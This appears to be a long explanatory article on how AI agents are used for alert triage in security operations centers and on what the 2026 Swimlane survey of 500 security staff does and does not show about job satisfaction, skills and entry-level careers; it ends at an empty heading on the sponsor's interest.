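# AI in security operations centers: the 2026 Swimlane survey on job satisfaction, skills and entry-level work

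## How a security operations center works and what AI does in it

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most medium and large organizations run one or pay an outside firm for the service. Much of the work is checking automatic warnings, nearly all of which need no action. Software built on large language models can now do a good part of that checking. On 30 September 2026 the security automation company Swimlane published *The New SOC Career Ladder*, a survey of 500 security operations staff in the United States and Britain. Respondents were generally pleased with AI, and they expected it to eliminate some entry-level jobs. Whether they are right depends on what those jobs involve and how much of that work the software can do.

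### The team and its tools

John Hubbard, an instructor at the security training company SANS Institute, divides SOC work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real attacks. Software has done most of the collection and detection for years. Computers, firewalls and login systems keep logs, which are records of what happens on them. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government's cyber agency, ACSC, explains that a SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers those logs in one place, where a security team can search them. The platform converts the logs to a common format, compares them with rules that describe possible attacks and raises an alert when activity matches a rule.

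The team that receives the alerts is often small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common team size was 2 to 10 people and that 79% of SOCs ran around the clock.

Analysts usually work in three tiers. Tier 1 analysts do triage, checking each new alert and either closing it or passing it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 passes on. Tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders that no alert has caught and reconstruct attacks from the traces, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review. They work alongside managers and the engineers who configure the platform. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a study of tools for security staff, describes a typical tier 1 analyst as having about one year in the field and a basic understanding of the employer's network. It describes tier 3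 analysts as the team's experts, who know exactly which data they want and dislike screens that slow them down.

### Why most alerts are false positives

A false positive is an alert raised by harmless activity. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which draws on interviews with 21 staff at seven SOCs, distinguishes two kinds. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security happened. One interviewee's customer sold a "drop table", apparently a folding one, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because attackers use the same phrase as a database command. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly detects what it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the interviews suggest that benign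 triggers make up most of it.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyzes logs of 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing center in Illinois. The center's SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with a successful attack. About 49% were benign triggers, and at least another 27% were real attacks that failed. From 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of the alerts, so nobody was reading all of them. The data come from a single site with an unusually open research network, so the shares would differ at a bank, but the order of magnitude is still useful.

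Security alerts are often false partly because attacks are rare, so even a small error rate on ordinary activity can produce far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a company sees a million logins a day, ten of them by attackers. A very good detection rule might catch all ten and wrongly flag only one in a thousand harmless logins. It would still produce about 1,000 false positives a day, so about 99% of its alerts would be false.

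The other part is that people write rules to fire too often rather than too seldom, because a missed attack may do far more harm than the minutes lost to a needless investigation. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats this difference as central to the triage problem. Interviewees also told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks pass doubtful alarms to the customer to be on the safe side. A team can't simply tighten its rules, either. At the Illinois center, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period, even with the rules as loose as they were.

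Constant time pressure and a stream of mostly false alerts cause alert fatigue. Analysts' attention slips, their decisions become less consistent, and they stop believing the alerts. In 2013, a newly installed detection tool at the American retailer Target spotted the malware that was about to steal customers' card data. The company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

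Someone still has to read the alert queue, and that person has usually been a beginner. The volume of alerts creates steady demand for staff. Many SOCs have a playbook in which experienced analysts set out the steps for each type of alert, and newcomers can escalate when they are unsure. The repetition also trains them. At one American university, students fill most of the tier 1 posts. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), who spent 14 months there, report 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, alongside two full-time analysts and two managers. Each student worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for one to two years. But frequent, repetitive work with a written procedure is also suited to automation, which is why the researchers chose triage as the task for their AI agent.

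### One suspicious login, by hand

The vendor Dropzone AI describes an alert about a manager at a financial organization. The manager's account signed in from Monroe, Louisiana, and less than ten minutes later from Denver, Colorado. Microsoft's login service flagged this as "atypical travel". Somebody may have stolen the password, or the manager may have been using a VPN, a relay that makes a connection seem to come from somewhere else.

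An analyst working by hand would follow roughly these steps. The checks come from Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky logins, and the advice on questioning the user and writing the report comes from a procedure by the software company Thread.

1. **Read the alert.** The analyst notes the account, the application, and the time, place and IP address (the network address of the connection) of both logins.
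2. **Check the user's history.** Does this person normally use this application, this browser and this device, and has the company registered the device? Has the account signed in from Denver before?
3. **Look up the addresses.** If the Denver address belongs to a VPN that the company has approved, the login is safe. The analyst then adds the VPN's addresses to a list of known locations, so that the same alert does not come back.
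4. **Look for other trouble.** A large download from a new location is a strong sign of an intruder. Similar logins on other accounts may mean a wider attack.
5. **Ask the user.** An intruder may be reading the account's email and chat, so the analyst has to think about which channel to use. Open questions work best ("where have you signed in from today?"), without mention of Monroe or Denver.
6. **Decide.** Microsoft's system offers three verdicts: safe, compromised, or dismissed. The last is for activity that is truly odd but not hostile, such as a test attack that the company itself ordered.
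7. **Contain the damage.** If the account is compromised, somebody ends its open sessions, resets the password or blocks the user. Thread's procedure treats an unexplained login in the same way when the user cannot be reached in time. Microsoft in fact advises containing the risk first, where possible by having the user reset the password, and investigating afterwards.
8. **Write the closing report.** It records both logins, each check, who confirmed what, and why the verdict follows.

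Step 6 takes very little of the time. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts spent much of a shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into another and waiting for the result.

### The same login with an AI agent

An AI agent in a SOC is a language model that can query the SOC's tools and carry out several steps of an investigation by itself. Banstola and colleagues built one that starts when an analyst gives it a ticket number. It retrieves the ticket and runs a series of lookups, using each result to choose the next. For a typical network alert, it checks the reputation of the outside address, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, finds which device had that internal address at the time, and identifies the device's owner. It then drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment, a recommendation and screenshots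 of the pages where it found its evidence.

For the Monroe and Denver login, an agent of this kind would take over steps 1 to 4 and the drafting of step 8. Dropzone AI's product starts by listing harmless and malicious explanations for the alert and planning checks that could tell them apart. It compares the login with the user's habits. According to Dropzone AI, it also checks what the account can access and whether a second login factor protects it.

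The analyst reads the draft, checks the evidence, and adds context that the logs don't contain. One team in the Oxford interviews couldn't explain a flood of strange network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. An agent with access to the same logs couldn't have explained it either. At the university, the analyst also makes the decision and closes the ticket. The agent there has read-only access to the SOC's systems, so a bad run wastes an investigation but does no direct damage. The remaining danger is that the analyst will believe a wrong draft.

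### Rules, chat assistants and agents

"AI in the SOC" can refer to different products, and the oldest form of automation often involves no AI. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms run playbooks, which are fixed instructions that people write in advance for software to follow. In an example from the software company Elastic, a workflow handles login alerts by searching the past 24 hours for a successful, low-risk login from the same IP address. If it finds one, it closes the alert without calling a language model or opening a case. Such a rule costs little to run and is predictable, but it can't handle situations its author did not foresee.

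Analysts who use a chat assistant ask it questions but still direct the investigation themselves. Sergio Medina and a colleague at Microsoft describe using the company's Security Copilot to investigate risky logins, with a prepared series of prompts so that analysts don't have to write their own questions each time.

An agent chooses its own next step. Some agents only investigate, like the one at the university. Others can act on what they find or trigger a playbook that does. Google's *Triage and respond to cases*, a manual for its security platform, describes a setup in which a verdict of "malicious" from the agent automatically cuts the computer off from the network, while "suspicious" only flags the case for review.

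One product may combine all of these. Elastic's workflow lets fixed rules close what they can and sends the remaining alerts to AI agents. This order is practical because quotas can limit how many alerts an agent investigates. Google limits its agent to around ten investigations an hour for each customer, according to its manual, and alerts beyond the quota need triage by hand. When a center receives tens of thousands of raw alerts a day, an agent with that limit is useful only after a lot of filtering.

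### What people still approve, and how many teams use AI

People most often keep control of actions that could interrupt someone's work. Google's playbooks can pause for approval before they isolate a computer or block an IP address. Dropzone AI's agent suspends users or ends their sessions on its own only if the customer has allowed it. Each team can loosen these approval settings, but teams have been slow to do so because they have seen so many false positives. During Target's 2013 breach, its detection tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off, which Alahmadi and colleagues regard as a normal choice.

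Google lets playbooks close alerts automatically once they are confirmed as benign, and Elastic's rule does the same. Closing an alert doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so it is easier to permit than actions that do, but if the software is wrong, an attack continues with no one looking at it.

The best recent figures on AI use come from *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 people working in security monitoring or operations. It found that 79% used AI or machine learning tools. Only 36% said the tools were a defined part of their SOC's operations, and 43% used them outside any defined workflow. The rest worked where such tools were forbidden, or did not know. Vendors' products were used unmodified by 38%, while 31% customized existing tools and 20% built their own.

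The 79% figure does not show how many teams use agents, because the question combines language models with machine learning, which security products contained long before chatbots. It also counts people, and several may work at the same SOC. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that, in a separate SANS survey, 78% of organizations were using AI in their cybersecurity strategy in 2026, up from 50% in 2025. Trust in the AI's decisions had become the most common obstacle to integrating it, named by 40%.

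The 43% may be the most important figure for tier 1 analysts. Crowley describes analysts who use AI tools on their own initiative, often with no agreed way to check the output, and thinks an analyst who trusts a bad answer is a bigger risk than a bad tool.

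## What the Swimlane survey asked and what staff answered

Swimlane surveyed 500 people at organizations that already use AI, including both those who run security teams and those who do the daily work. It conducted the survey between August and September 2026 and published the results on 30 September. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) covered them the same day. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) followed on 1 October on the trade site Cybersecurity Dive, and the Irish site TechCentral reprinted it as *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026). *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) focused most on junior staff.

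### Job satisfaction

In the survey, 88% of respondents, or about 440 people, said AI had improved their job satisfaction. This figure, from Muncaster, seems to include both large and small improvements, since Zorz also reports results for people whose satisfaction rose "significantly".

Respondents were judging a change in their job satisfaction, so the result doesn't show that 88% of SOC staff like their work. An analyst who hated the job two years ago and merely dislikes it now would count among the 88%, while one who has always loved it might not. The result also doesn't show that fewer staff will quit. Kitson notes that burnout has led many security workers to consider leaving and suggests that a lighter workload could help, which is plausible but goes beyond what these respondents said.

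Swimlane's own announcement, *As AI Reshapes the SOC Career Ladder, Satisfaction Rises for 91%*, has a different number in its title from the 88% found for the whole sample. Kitson and Zorz both give 91% for a much smaller group, the quarter of respondents who said AI had limited their skills. The three-point difference matters little in practice, but 88% is the better figure to quote for the survey.

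### What changed in the daily work

When asked about the biggest effects of AI, 47% of respondents put "greater capacity" in their top two. Kitson appears to describe the same answer as being able to manage more security activities. That means the team gets through more work, but doesn't necessarily have less to do. Since respondents could name only two effects, some of the other 53% may also have gained capacity but thought other changes mattered more.

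According to Muncaster, 43% of staff said they spent less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities. He also reports that 35% said they had more time to investigate complex threats, and the same share said they could focus more on strategic work or work with other departments. These groups may overlap, so adding the percentages could count some people more than once.

Even the largest of these shares is under half, while 88% were more satisfied, so many people who enjoyed their work more did not report the shift from routine to interesting tasks that usually explains such a finding. They may have had other reasons. For example, an assistant that drafts the closing report removes a chore without changing anyone's responsibilities.

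Kitson reports that more than four in ten respondents said AI had cut the time they spent investigating known threat patterns. About a third said it had sped up recommendations for remediation (repairing the damage and fixing the weakness that let the attacker in), and a similar share said it had saved them time reviewing and triaging alerts.

Only about a third of these respondents reported saving time on triage, which is lower than one might expect given that all of them worked somewhere that used AI. Most beginners start in triage, so a forecast that AI will close off entry-level work depends largely on what happens to it. Part of the reason for the low figure may be that many respondents, such as managers and tier 3 analysts, have little triage time to save. Fixed rules may also have been closing the easiest alerts for years before language models arrived.

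### Skills gained and skills limited

Respondents were more clearly divided on skills. About 310 of them (62%) said AI was helping them develop their security skills, while about 120 (24%) said it was limiting their ability to build them.

Zorz reports that job satisfaction improved for 92% of those who felt helped by AI and 91% of those who felt held back. An analyst can therefore feel that they are learning less and still enjoy the job more. Zorz concludes that a satisfied analyst may be growing into a senior investigator or may just have a lighter workload, and that a manager can't tell which from a satisfaction survey.

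If nobody gave both answers, 14% of the sample, or about 70 people, reported neither effect on their skills. The two larger groups account for about 79 of the 88 percentage points of improved satisfaction (62% × 92% plus 24% × 91%). The other 9 points must come from those 70 people, so only about two-thirds of them were more satisfied. Because the published figures are rounded, that share could be anywhere from 56% to 73%, still well below 91%. One possible explanation is that these people hardly use the tools, so AI has changed neither their skills nor their job satisfaction. If so, the people who feel held back are as satisfied as the rest partly because AI has changed their work too.

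Nearly six in ten respondents said AI had created new opportunities to practice strategic decision-making. Kitson quotes Swimlane's explanation that as AI does more of the investigating, analysts spend more time "validating evidence, handling exceptions and making higher-impact decisions".

This suggests that "skills" covers at least two things. Suppose an agent handles the Monroe and Denver login from the previous section. The analyst no longer searches the login history or looks up the two addresses, and so gets less practice at reading logs. But the analyst may now decide twenty such cases a day instead of five, and so get more practice at making decisions. That person could honestly say either that AI had helped their skills or that it had limited them. Geller summarizes the finding as AI helping some workers to develop while hampering others, but some workers may well belong in both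 groups.

All of these answers are also self-assessments, because Swimlane asked people whether they were learning and did not test what they could do. People are reasonably good at noticing that they no longer do a task, but less able to notice that they never acquired a skill. This matters most for beginners, who have no earlier unaided work to compare with.

### Confidence in catching AI mistakes

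Zorz reports that staff spend a growing part of the working day on validation, which means checking the AI's evidence and conclusion before acting. According to Muncaster, 92% of respondents were confident that they could identify an "incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation".

That number calls for caution, both because confidence is not ability and because analysts mostly don't find out about the AI mistakes they miss. A wrongly closed alert looks just like a rightly closed one until an attack comes to light, which may take months or never happen. An analyst who has caught ten bad recommendations remembers ten successes and is likely to feel highly confident, whether the tool made eleven mistakes or forty.

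Of the respondents, 48% said they would rely on their own judgment if the AI's recommendation conflicted with the available evidence or could disrupt business operations. In the login example, the recommendation would conflict with the evidence if the agent called the Denver login a harmless VPN connection but the analyst found that the address did not belong to the company's VPN. It could disrupt operations if the agent proposed locking the manager's account an hour before a deadline that depended on access to the account.

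The 48% figure probably doesn't mean that a majority would follow the AI against the evidence. Zorz describes these two situations as the ones in which respondents "most often" trusted themselves, so the question seems to have offered a list of circumstances to choose from. Choosing another circumstance wouldn't mean that a respondent would ignore the evidence. Zorz adds that few respondents simply go along with the AI unless it is wrong.

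Respondents also named their main worry about the spread of AI in the SOC. About one in five chose over-reliance, meaning accepting AI output without the checking it needs. This was the most common answer, just ahead of the exposure of sensitive data, but worries varied widely.

Since 92% of respondents trust themselves to catch a mistake and only 8% do not, at least a tenth of the sample must have been confident in their own checking and still worried most about over-reliance. These answers may be compatible because, in the wording Kitson reports, the worry is about the respondent's team, and people may trust their own checking more than their colleagues'. They may also be thinking of future staff, since an analyst who can catch errors now, after years of working cases by hand, might reasonably doubt that a newcomer will be able to.

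### What respondents expected for analysts' careers

In the most widely quoted result, 47% of respondents expected AI to create a steeper path into the profession. Muncaster breaks that figure down into the two answers behind it, and the full set of answers is below. The numbers of people are calculated from a sample of 500.

| Expected effect of AI on the SOC career path | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
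| New specialized roles in AI oversight, validation and orchestration | 41% | about 205 |
| Higher requirements for entry-level roles | 37% | about 185 |
| Fewer opportunities for junior analysts to gain experience | 10% | about 50 |
| Career path largely unchanged | 1% | about 5 |
| All other answers | 11% | about 55 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the four published shares from 100%. This assumes that each person chose one answer. The figures support that assumption, because the 37% and 10% combine to 47% only if nobody gave both answers, and the four published shares total less than 100%.

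"Orchestration" in the first row means coordinating several AI systems and other tools, for instance by deciding which alerts go to a fixed rule, an agent or a person. That row was the most common single answer at 41%, four points ahead of higher entry requirements. The two discouraging answers total 47%, so whether the survey's main finding is new jobs or a harder start depends on whether those two are combined.

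The two discouraging answers also differ from each other. Higher requirements mean that junior jobs still exist but employers ask for more, perhaps a certificate or a year or two of experience. Fewer opportunities to gain experience could mean that there are fewer junior jobs, or that people in them get less practice because software handles the simple cases. Swimlane's respondents may have split between these two readings.

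A small share of respondents expected traditional roles to shrink, according to Zorz. They must be counted in the last row of the table, so they can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample.

If people could give only one answer, though, each share includes only those who thought that change was the most important. A team leader who expected new oversight roles, tougher entry requirements and a smaller tier 1 would appear in only one row. The 41% who expect oversight roles, the 47% who expect a steeper path and the small group who expect roles to shrink are therefore probably all undercounts.

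The new roles consist of checking and directing AI systems, and checking an investigation normally takes someone who knows how to carry one out. If software takes the simple cases, beginners lose the practice that would qualify them for these roles. Zorz calls this a squeeze, because employers raise their requirements while the casework that helped people meet them disappears. The reported answers don't show whether respondents thought beginners could start in the oversight jobs, so the 41% who expect new roles aren't necessarily predicting openings for newcomers.

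### From a steeper path to eliminated jobs

Geller's article carries the summary "AI is likely to eliminate some entry-level SOC roles, a survey found". The answers don't support this as a finding. The most common discouraging answer was that entry-level jobs would have higher requirements, which doesn't mean they would be eliminated. At most 21% of the sample chose an answer about disappearing jobs, and that figure assumes that all of the 10% who foresaw fewer opportunities meant fewer jobs and that everyone in the last row of the table expected roles to shrink. The true share is almost certainly lower.

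The body of the article, which Kitson reprints, is worded more like the answers, with 47% predicting that SOC analyst careers would be "harder to get". The article's explanation is that companies will automate work that machines can do more cheaply. Some respondents may well have had this in mind, but the answer options as Muncaster reports them do not mention cost. An employer could also raise entry requirements because the remaining work is harder or because many people are applying.

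The summary is still partly reasonable. A first job that now requires two years of experience is effectively gone for someone who has none. If enough employers added such a requirement, the number of "entry-level" posts could stay the same while the number open to real beginners fell sharply. The respondents may therefore have been describing a change that beginners would experience as elimination. But they did not forecast how many jobs there will be, and they had little reason to know, since most analysts can see their own team's work change long before they can see a hiring budget.

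The title of Swimlane's announcement ends with "but Entry Gets Harder for Nearly Half", which reads as though nearly half of some group were already finding it harder to get in. The 47% were people already working in the field who predicted that entry would get harder for others. The survey did not include job seekers as a group, so the figure is an informed guess about entry-level work by people who see that work from inside. Job advertisements and hiring records can show whether employers are asking for more or hiring fewer beginners.

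### What Swimlane recommends

The report concludes that the next phase of AI adoption "will depend on workforce design", meaning how employers define jobs and train people for them. Muncaster quotes three recommendations for security leaders.

One is to make AI oversight a formal responsibility. Much of this work seems to have been unplanned. Zorz reports that about four in ten respondents said their organization had formally rewritten analysts' roles around higher-value work, while a similar share said duties had drifted with no formal change. Where duties drift, an analyst may spend hours a week checking an AI agent's conclusions while the job description still describes manual triage. No one has decided how thorough those checks should be or how much time they should get on a busy shift. Crowley's SANS survey similarly found many analysts using AI outside any defined workflow.

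Swimlane also advises leaders to measure skill growth separately from satisfaction. Of the three recommendations, this one has the best support in the survey's data. Satisfaction was 91% in one group and 92% in the other, so a manager who asked only whether staff were happy couldn't identify the 120 people who felt held back. Asking about skills directly would help, but it would still miss people who don't know what they haven't learned. A manager would do better to have analysts work some cases without the AI and look at the results.

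The last recommendation is to give junior analysts structured opportunities to develop investigative judgment. Cody Cornell, Swimlane's chief executive, says routine work has been one of the ways analysts learn the fundamentals, so employers need to rethink training and career paths as software takes over more of it. Otherwise, he says, people will not develop the judgment "to know when AI is right and when it is not". The survey supports the concern, since a quarter of respondents reported limited skills and nearly half expected it to become harder to enter the field. But Swimlane did not compare teams that train juniors in a structured way with teams that don't, so the survey doesn't show whether such training helps.

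Such training also takes staff time. AI may free some, but respondents most often named "greater capacity" as its effect, and a team that uses its spare hours for more security work has none left for teaching. Someone in charge would have to reserve the time and accept that a junior analyst working a case by hand is slower than the agent.

Mike Lyborg, who heads security at Swimlane, is more concerned with whether the tools give analysts enough information to decide when to trust the AI. Lyborg thinks analysts should be able to follow its reasoning, know what it is about to do, and stop it before it does anything serious. "Accountability still belongs with people," Lyborg told the press. This standard is sensible, and it demands more than a simple approval button. In the login case, an analyst who sees only "benign, 95% confidence" can approve or refuse but has nothing to check. If the analyst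 can see that the agent matched the Denver address to a list of approved VPNs, they can check that list.

Lyborg's conditions also describe features that a vendor can sell. In a March announcement about its 2025 business, Swimlane (2026) said that it had automated 94% of tier 1 and tier 2 alerts. None of the three recommendations is to automate less or to deliberately leave some routine alerts to beginners, although that would be the most direct way to preserve the practice whose loss Cornell describes.

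## What the survey's design can and cannot show

### Satisfaction and skill growth

The survey's most informative result is that job satisfaction improved at nearly the same rate among people who said AI was helping their skills and people who said it was limiting them. It improved for 92% of the first group (about 285 of roughly 310 people) and 91% of the second (about 109 of roughly 120). One more person reporting an improvement in the second group would have closed the gap.

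Groups of this size can't show that the two are exactly alike. If Swimlane had picked its respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 310 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 120) ≈ 0.06,

or about six points either way. Among all such staff, then, those who feel held back might be up to seven points less likely than the others to report higher satisfaction, or up to five points more likely. But a gap of 20 points would almost certainly have shown up.

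A manager could use satisfaction as a sign of skill growth only if analysts who were learning reported different levels of satisfaction from those who weren't. In the whole sample, 24% said AI was limiting their skills, compared with 25% (109 of about 440) of those who said AI had made their job more satisfying. A manager who knows only that an analyst is more satisfied therefore knows practically nothing about the analyst's skills.

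The 14% who reported neither effect on their skills look different, since only about 65% of them can have been more satisfied. This group has about 70 people, so chance could move that figure by 11 points either way, but it would still be well below 91%.

These people may hardly use the tools, but the same pattern could come from how people answer surveys. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) warns in its best-practice guidance that respondents may favor "yes" or "agree" to please whoever is asking. People with that habit would tend to report both an effect on their skills and higher satisfaction, while people without it would more often be in the 14%.

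"Improved" also includes small improvements. Nine in ten people in both groups reported improvement, which leaves little room for a difference between the groups. The survey's question about big improvements leaves more room, and answers to it did vary by firm size.

### Leaders and practitioners

Swimlane also compared leaders, who run security teams, with practitioners, who do the daily work. According to Kitson, 74% of leaders called their organization's use of AI extensive, compared with 49% of practitioners. Kitson also reports that 52% of leaders said they could manage more security activities, compared with 36% of practitioners. Zorz adds that leaders reported more role redesign and more satisfaction than practitioners did.

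The survey cannot show whether leaders overrate their AI tools, because the leaders and practitioners came from different organizations. A leader at a bank where AI agents handle most alerts and an analyst at a hospital that has just bought a chat assistant would answer differently, and both would be right. Swimlane acknowledges that the figures "do not show leaders and practitioners disagreeing about identical environments". Even at the same organization, a leader and an analyst could honestly differ, because the leader sees AI used in several departments while the analyst sees one alert queue. A survey could test whether leaders misjudge their own teams by questioning both groups at the same organizations and checking their answers against records of how the tools are used.

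The same percentages give a clue about who answered. Managing more security activities seems to be the "greater capacity" answer that 47% of the whole sample chose. If it is, the share of leaders in the sample must be about

(47 − 36) / (52 − 36) ≈ 0.69,

since only that mixture of 52% and 36% averages out at 47%. With rounding, the share could be anywhere from 62% to 75%. Most of the "SOC staff" in the headlines would then be people who run teams, and the overall 88% for improved satisfaction would reflect leaders' experience more than analysts'. On the other hand, the forecasts about entry-level jobs would deserve somewhat more weight, because leaders often decide what a junior post requires.

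Swimlane's *The Perception Gap* (2026), released five months earlier in April, reported a similar gap. Sapio Research, a market research firm, surveyed 500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers online in February and March, all at American and British companies with at least 1,000 employees. The report compared top executives with managers. Swimlane's release calls the managers practitioners who rely on the tools daily, but everyone surveyed was a decision-maker, so the survey offers little evidence about tier 1 analysts. Some of these "practitioners" might well have counted as leaders in the September survey.

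Other organizations have found similar gaps. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* describes a 2025 survey of 1,000 security professionals, which Sapio Research ran for the security vendor Exabeam. In its 2026 survey, the SANS Institute, where Hubbard teaches, asked about management's attention to staffing, which is unrelated to AI.

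| Survey | Answer | Senior group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimlane, September 2026 | AI use is extensive | 74% of leaders | 49% of practitioners |
| Swimlane, September 2026 | Can manage more security activities | 52% of leaders | 36% of practitioners |
| Swimlane, April 2026 | Very confident in AI's outputs | 67% of top executives | 21% of managers |
| Swimlane, April 2026 | AI exceeded expectations | 52% of top executives | 17% of managers |
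| Exabeam, 2025 | AI significantly improved productivity | 71% of executives | 22% of analysts |
| SANS, 2026 | Management pays close attention to SOC hiring and retention | 59% of leaders | 32% of practitioners |

The SANS figures suggest that part of the gap has little to do with AI. Senior people may rate their own organizations more favorably, perhaps because they made the decisions being rated. They aren't more positive about everything, though. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that executives were 1.6 times more worried about AI governance than their teams, based on a survey of 500 professionals by the research firm Omdia.

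Swimlane's April and September surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the much narrower gaps in September don't mean that leaders and staff have moved closer together. AAPOR advises, "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." The confidence figures don't show a rise in trust in AI either. In April, 21% of managers were very confident in the AI's outputs, while in September, 92% of respondents were confident in their own ability to spot a bad recommendation. An analyst who distrusts the tool and checks everything could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

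In April, Swimlane's security chief, Mike Lyborg, called the gap a communication problem, not a technology problem. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they are equally consistent with the tools working less well than executives think. Security Today's *Cyber Threat Readiness Report Reveals Misalignment Between Execs, Security Analysts* (2023) covered an earlier Swimlane survey with much the same message.

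### Redesigned jobs and very large firms

Zorz reports that about four in ten respondents worked for employers that had formally redesigned analysts' roles, and that 71% of this group said AI had significantly raised their satisfaction. Zorz concludes that written-down roles are associated with happier analysts. If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 71% would be about six percentage points.

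A formal job redesign could well make analysts happier by clarifying what their employer expects and perhaps giving them official time to check the AI's work. But satisfaction could also have led to the redesign, if employers rewrote job descriptions after the tools proved popular. A third factor could also produce both, since an employer with money and good managers may buy better tools and take more care over job descriptions.

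The mix of leaders and practitioners could also explain the link between redesign and satisfaction, since leaders reported more of both. In an invented sample of 100 leaders and 100 practitioners, 60 leaders and 20 practitioners report a redesign. Whether or not their roles were redesigned, 70% of leaders and 40% of practitioners are much more satisfied. Among the 80 people with redesigned roles, 50 are much more satisfied (63%), compared with 60 of the other 120 (50%). Redesign has no effect in this example, and the 13-point gap appears only because leaders make up a larger share of the people with redesigned roles.

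Comparing leaders only with leaders and practitioners only with practitioners would remove that distortion. Following the same teams before and after a redesign would be better still. Until someone does this, it is reasonable for an employer to write down who checks the AI's work, but not to count on this raising satisfaction.

Staff at companies with at least 10,000 employees were half as likely as staff at midsize companies to report large gains in satisfaction, according to Zorz. That could mean 30% against 60% or 10% against 20%, which would be very different findings. The gap also has several plausible explanations. Very large firms may have automated their easiest alerts years ago with fixed rules, leaving less drudgery for AI to remove. Their analysts may have narrower jobs, so time saved on triage doesn't turn into more interesting work. Or more of these firms' respondents may have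 been practitioners, who were less upbeat in general. Whatever the reason, the survey's average result is a poor guide to what a bank with 50,000 employees can expect.

### People the survey left out

Swimlane surveyed only organizations that already use AI. A company that tried an AI agent, found it useless and dropped all its AI tools would not have qualified. The results therefore describe organizations that have kept AI so far, and they can't show what will happen at a SOC that has yet to adopt it.

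The survey also covered only people who work in security now, so it left out those who had lost their jobs, moved to another field or never got a first job. Suppose a SOC with ten analysts introduces AI and lets three go. If six of the remaining seven enjoy their work more, a survey of the team will find that 86% are more satisfied, but those six are 60% of the original ten.

This gap seriously weakens the claim that AI is good for people in the profession. It weakens claims about entry-level work even more, because the people most affected are outside the sample. It matters little for questions such as how analysts spend their time, which only working analysts can answer.

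Unemployed graduates who want SOC jobs had no chance of entering Swimlane's survey, and weighting can't correct for their absence. Survey firms often use weighting to repair an unbalanced sample. If it has too few women, for example, they can count each woman's answers more heavily. But when a group is missing altogether, there are no answers to count. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, makes this point about people without internet access. Common methods for adjusting online samples assume that everyone had some chance of taking part, and these people had none.

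### Online panels and the margin of error

Swimlane usually uses online surveys with email invitations. Sapio Research ran the April survey this way, and also one in August 2024. For the August survey, Swimlane again reports 500 respondents at American and British companies with at least 1,000 employees. The September survey also had 500 respondents in these two countries, so it probably used a similar method.

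The respondents in such surveys usually come from opt-in panels, lists of people who sign up to answer questions, often for a small payment. They are not a random sample of SOC staff, and no complete list of SOC staff exists to draw one from. The *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (2010) notes that researchers who use such samples generally agree that they carry significant biases. *The Accuracy of Measurements* compared several types of American survey sample on 50 measures with known correct values and found that opt-in internet panels were the least accurate. No such benchmark exists for the feelings of SOC staff, so nobody can say how far off Swimlane's figures are.

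If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 47% who expect a steeper path into the profession would be

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 500) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points, giving a range of about 43% to 51%. This calculation covers only the luck of the draw, meaning the chance that a random selection happens to include too many or too few people with a given opinion. It doesn't cover bias in who signs up for panels, who accepts the invitation or which employers qualify. With 5,000 respondents from the same source, the margin would shrink to 1.4 points and the bias would stay the same. AAPOR therefore regards a margin of sampling error on an opt-in sample as misleading. The margins in this section are useful only as a minimum: a difference too small to stand out in a random sample certainly doesn't stand out in this one.

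Some respondents may not be who they say they are. In *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), the pollster Gary Langer collected recent cases for AAPOR's annual conference. American prosecutors charged eight people over a scheme to bill $10 million for fraudulent survey data, in which paid helpers posed as genuine respondents. A 2026 study of several online panels found signs of AI bots in 6% to 20% of responses, and in 41% at one panel. Langer also describes people who claim any hobby or habit that might qualify them for a paid survey. A survey of SOC staff seems vulnerable to such false claims, since a panel company can't easily check whether someone triages alerts for a living.

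These cases concern other surveys, and even a fair amount of fraud would not change Swimlane's largest figures much. If 50 of the 500 responses were fake and all 50 reported higher satisfaction, removing them would lower that share from 88% to 87% (390 of 450). Bad answers could distort the smaller results more. Only about 50 people expected fewer opportunities for juniors to gain experience, and a few dozen careless or invented answers could double that number or remove most of it.

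### The sponsor's interest

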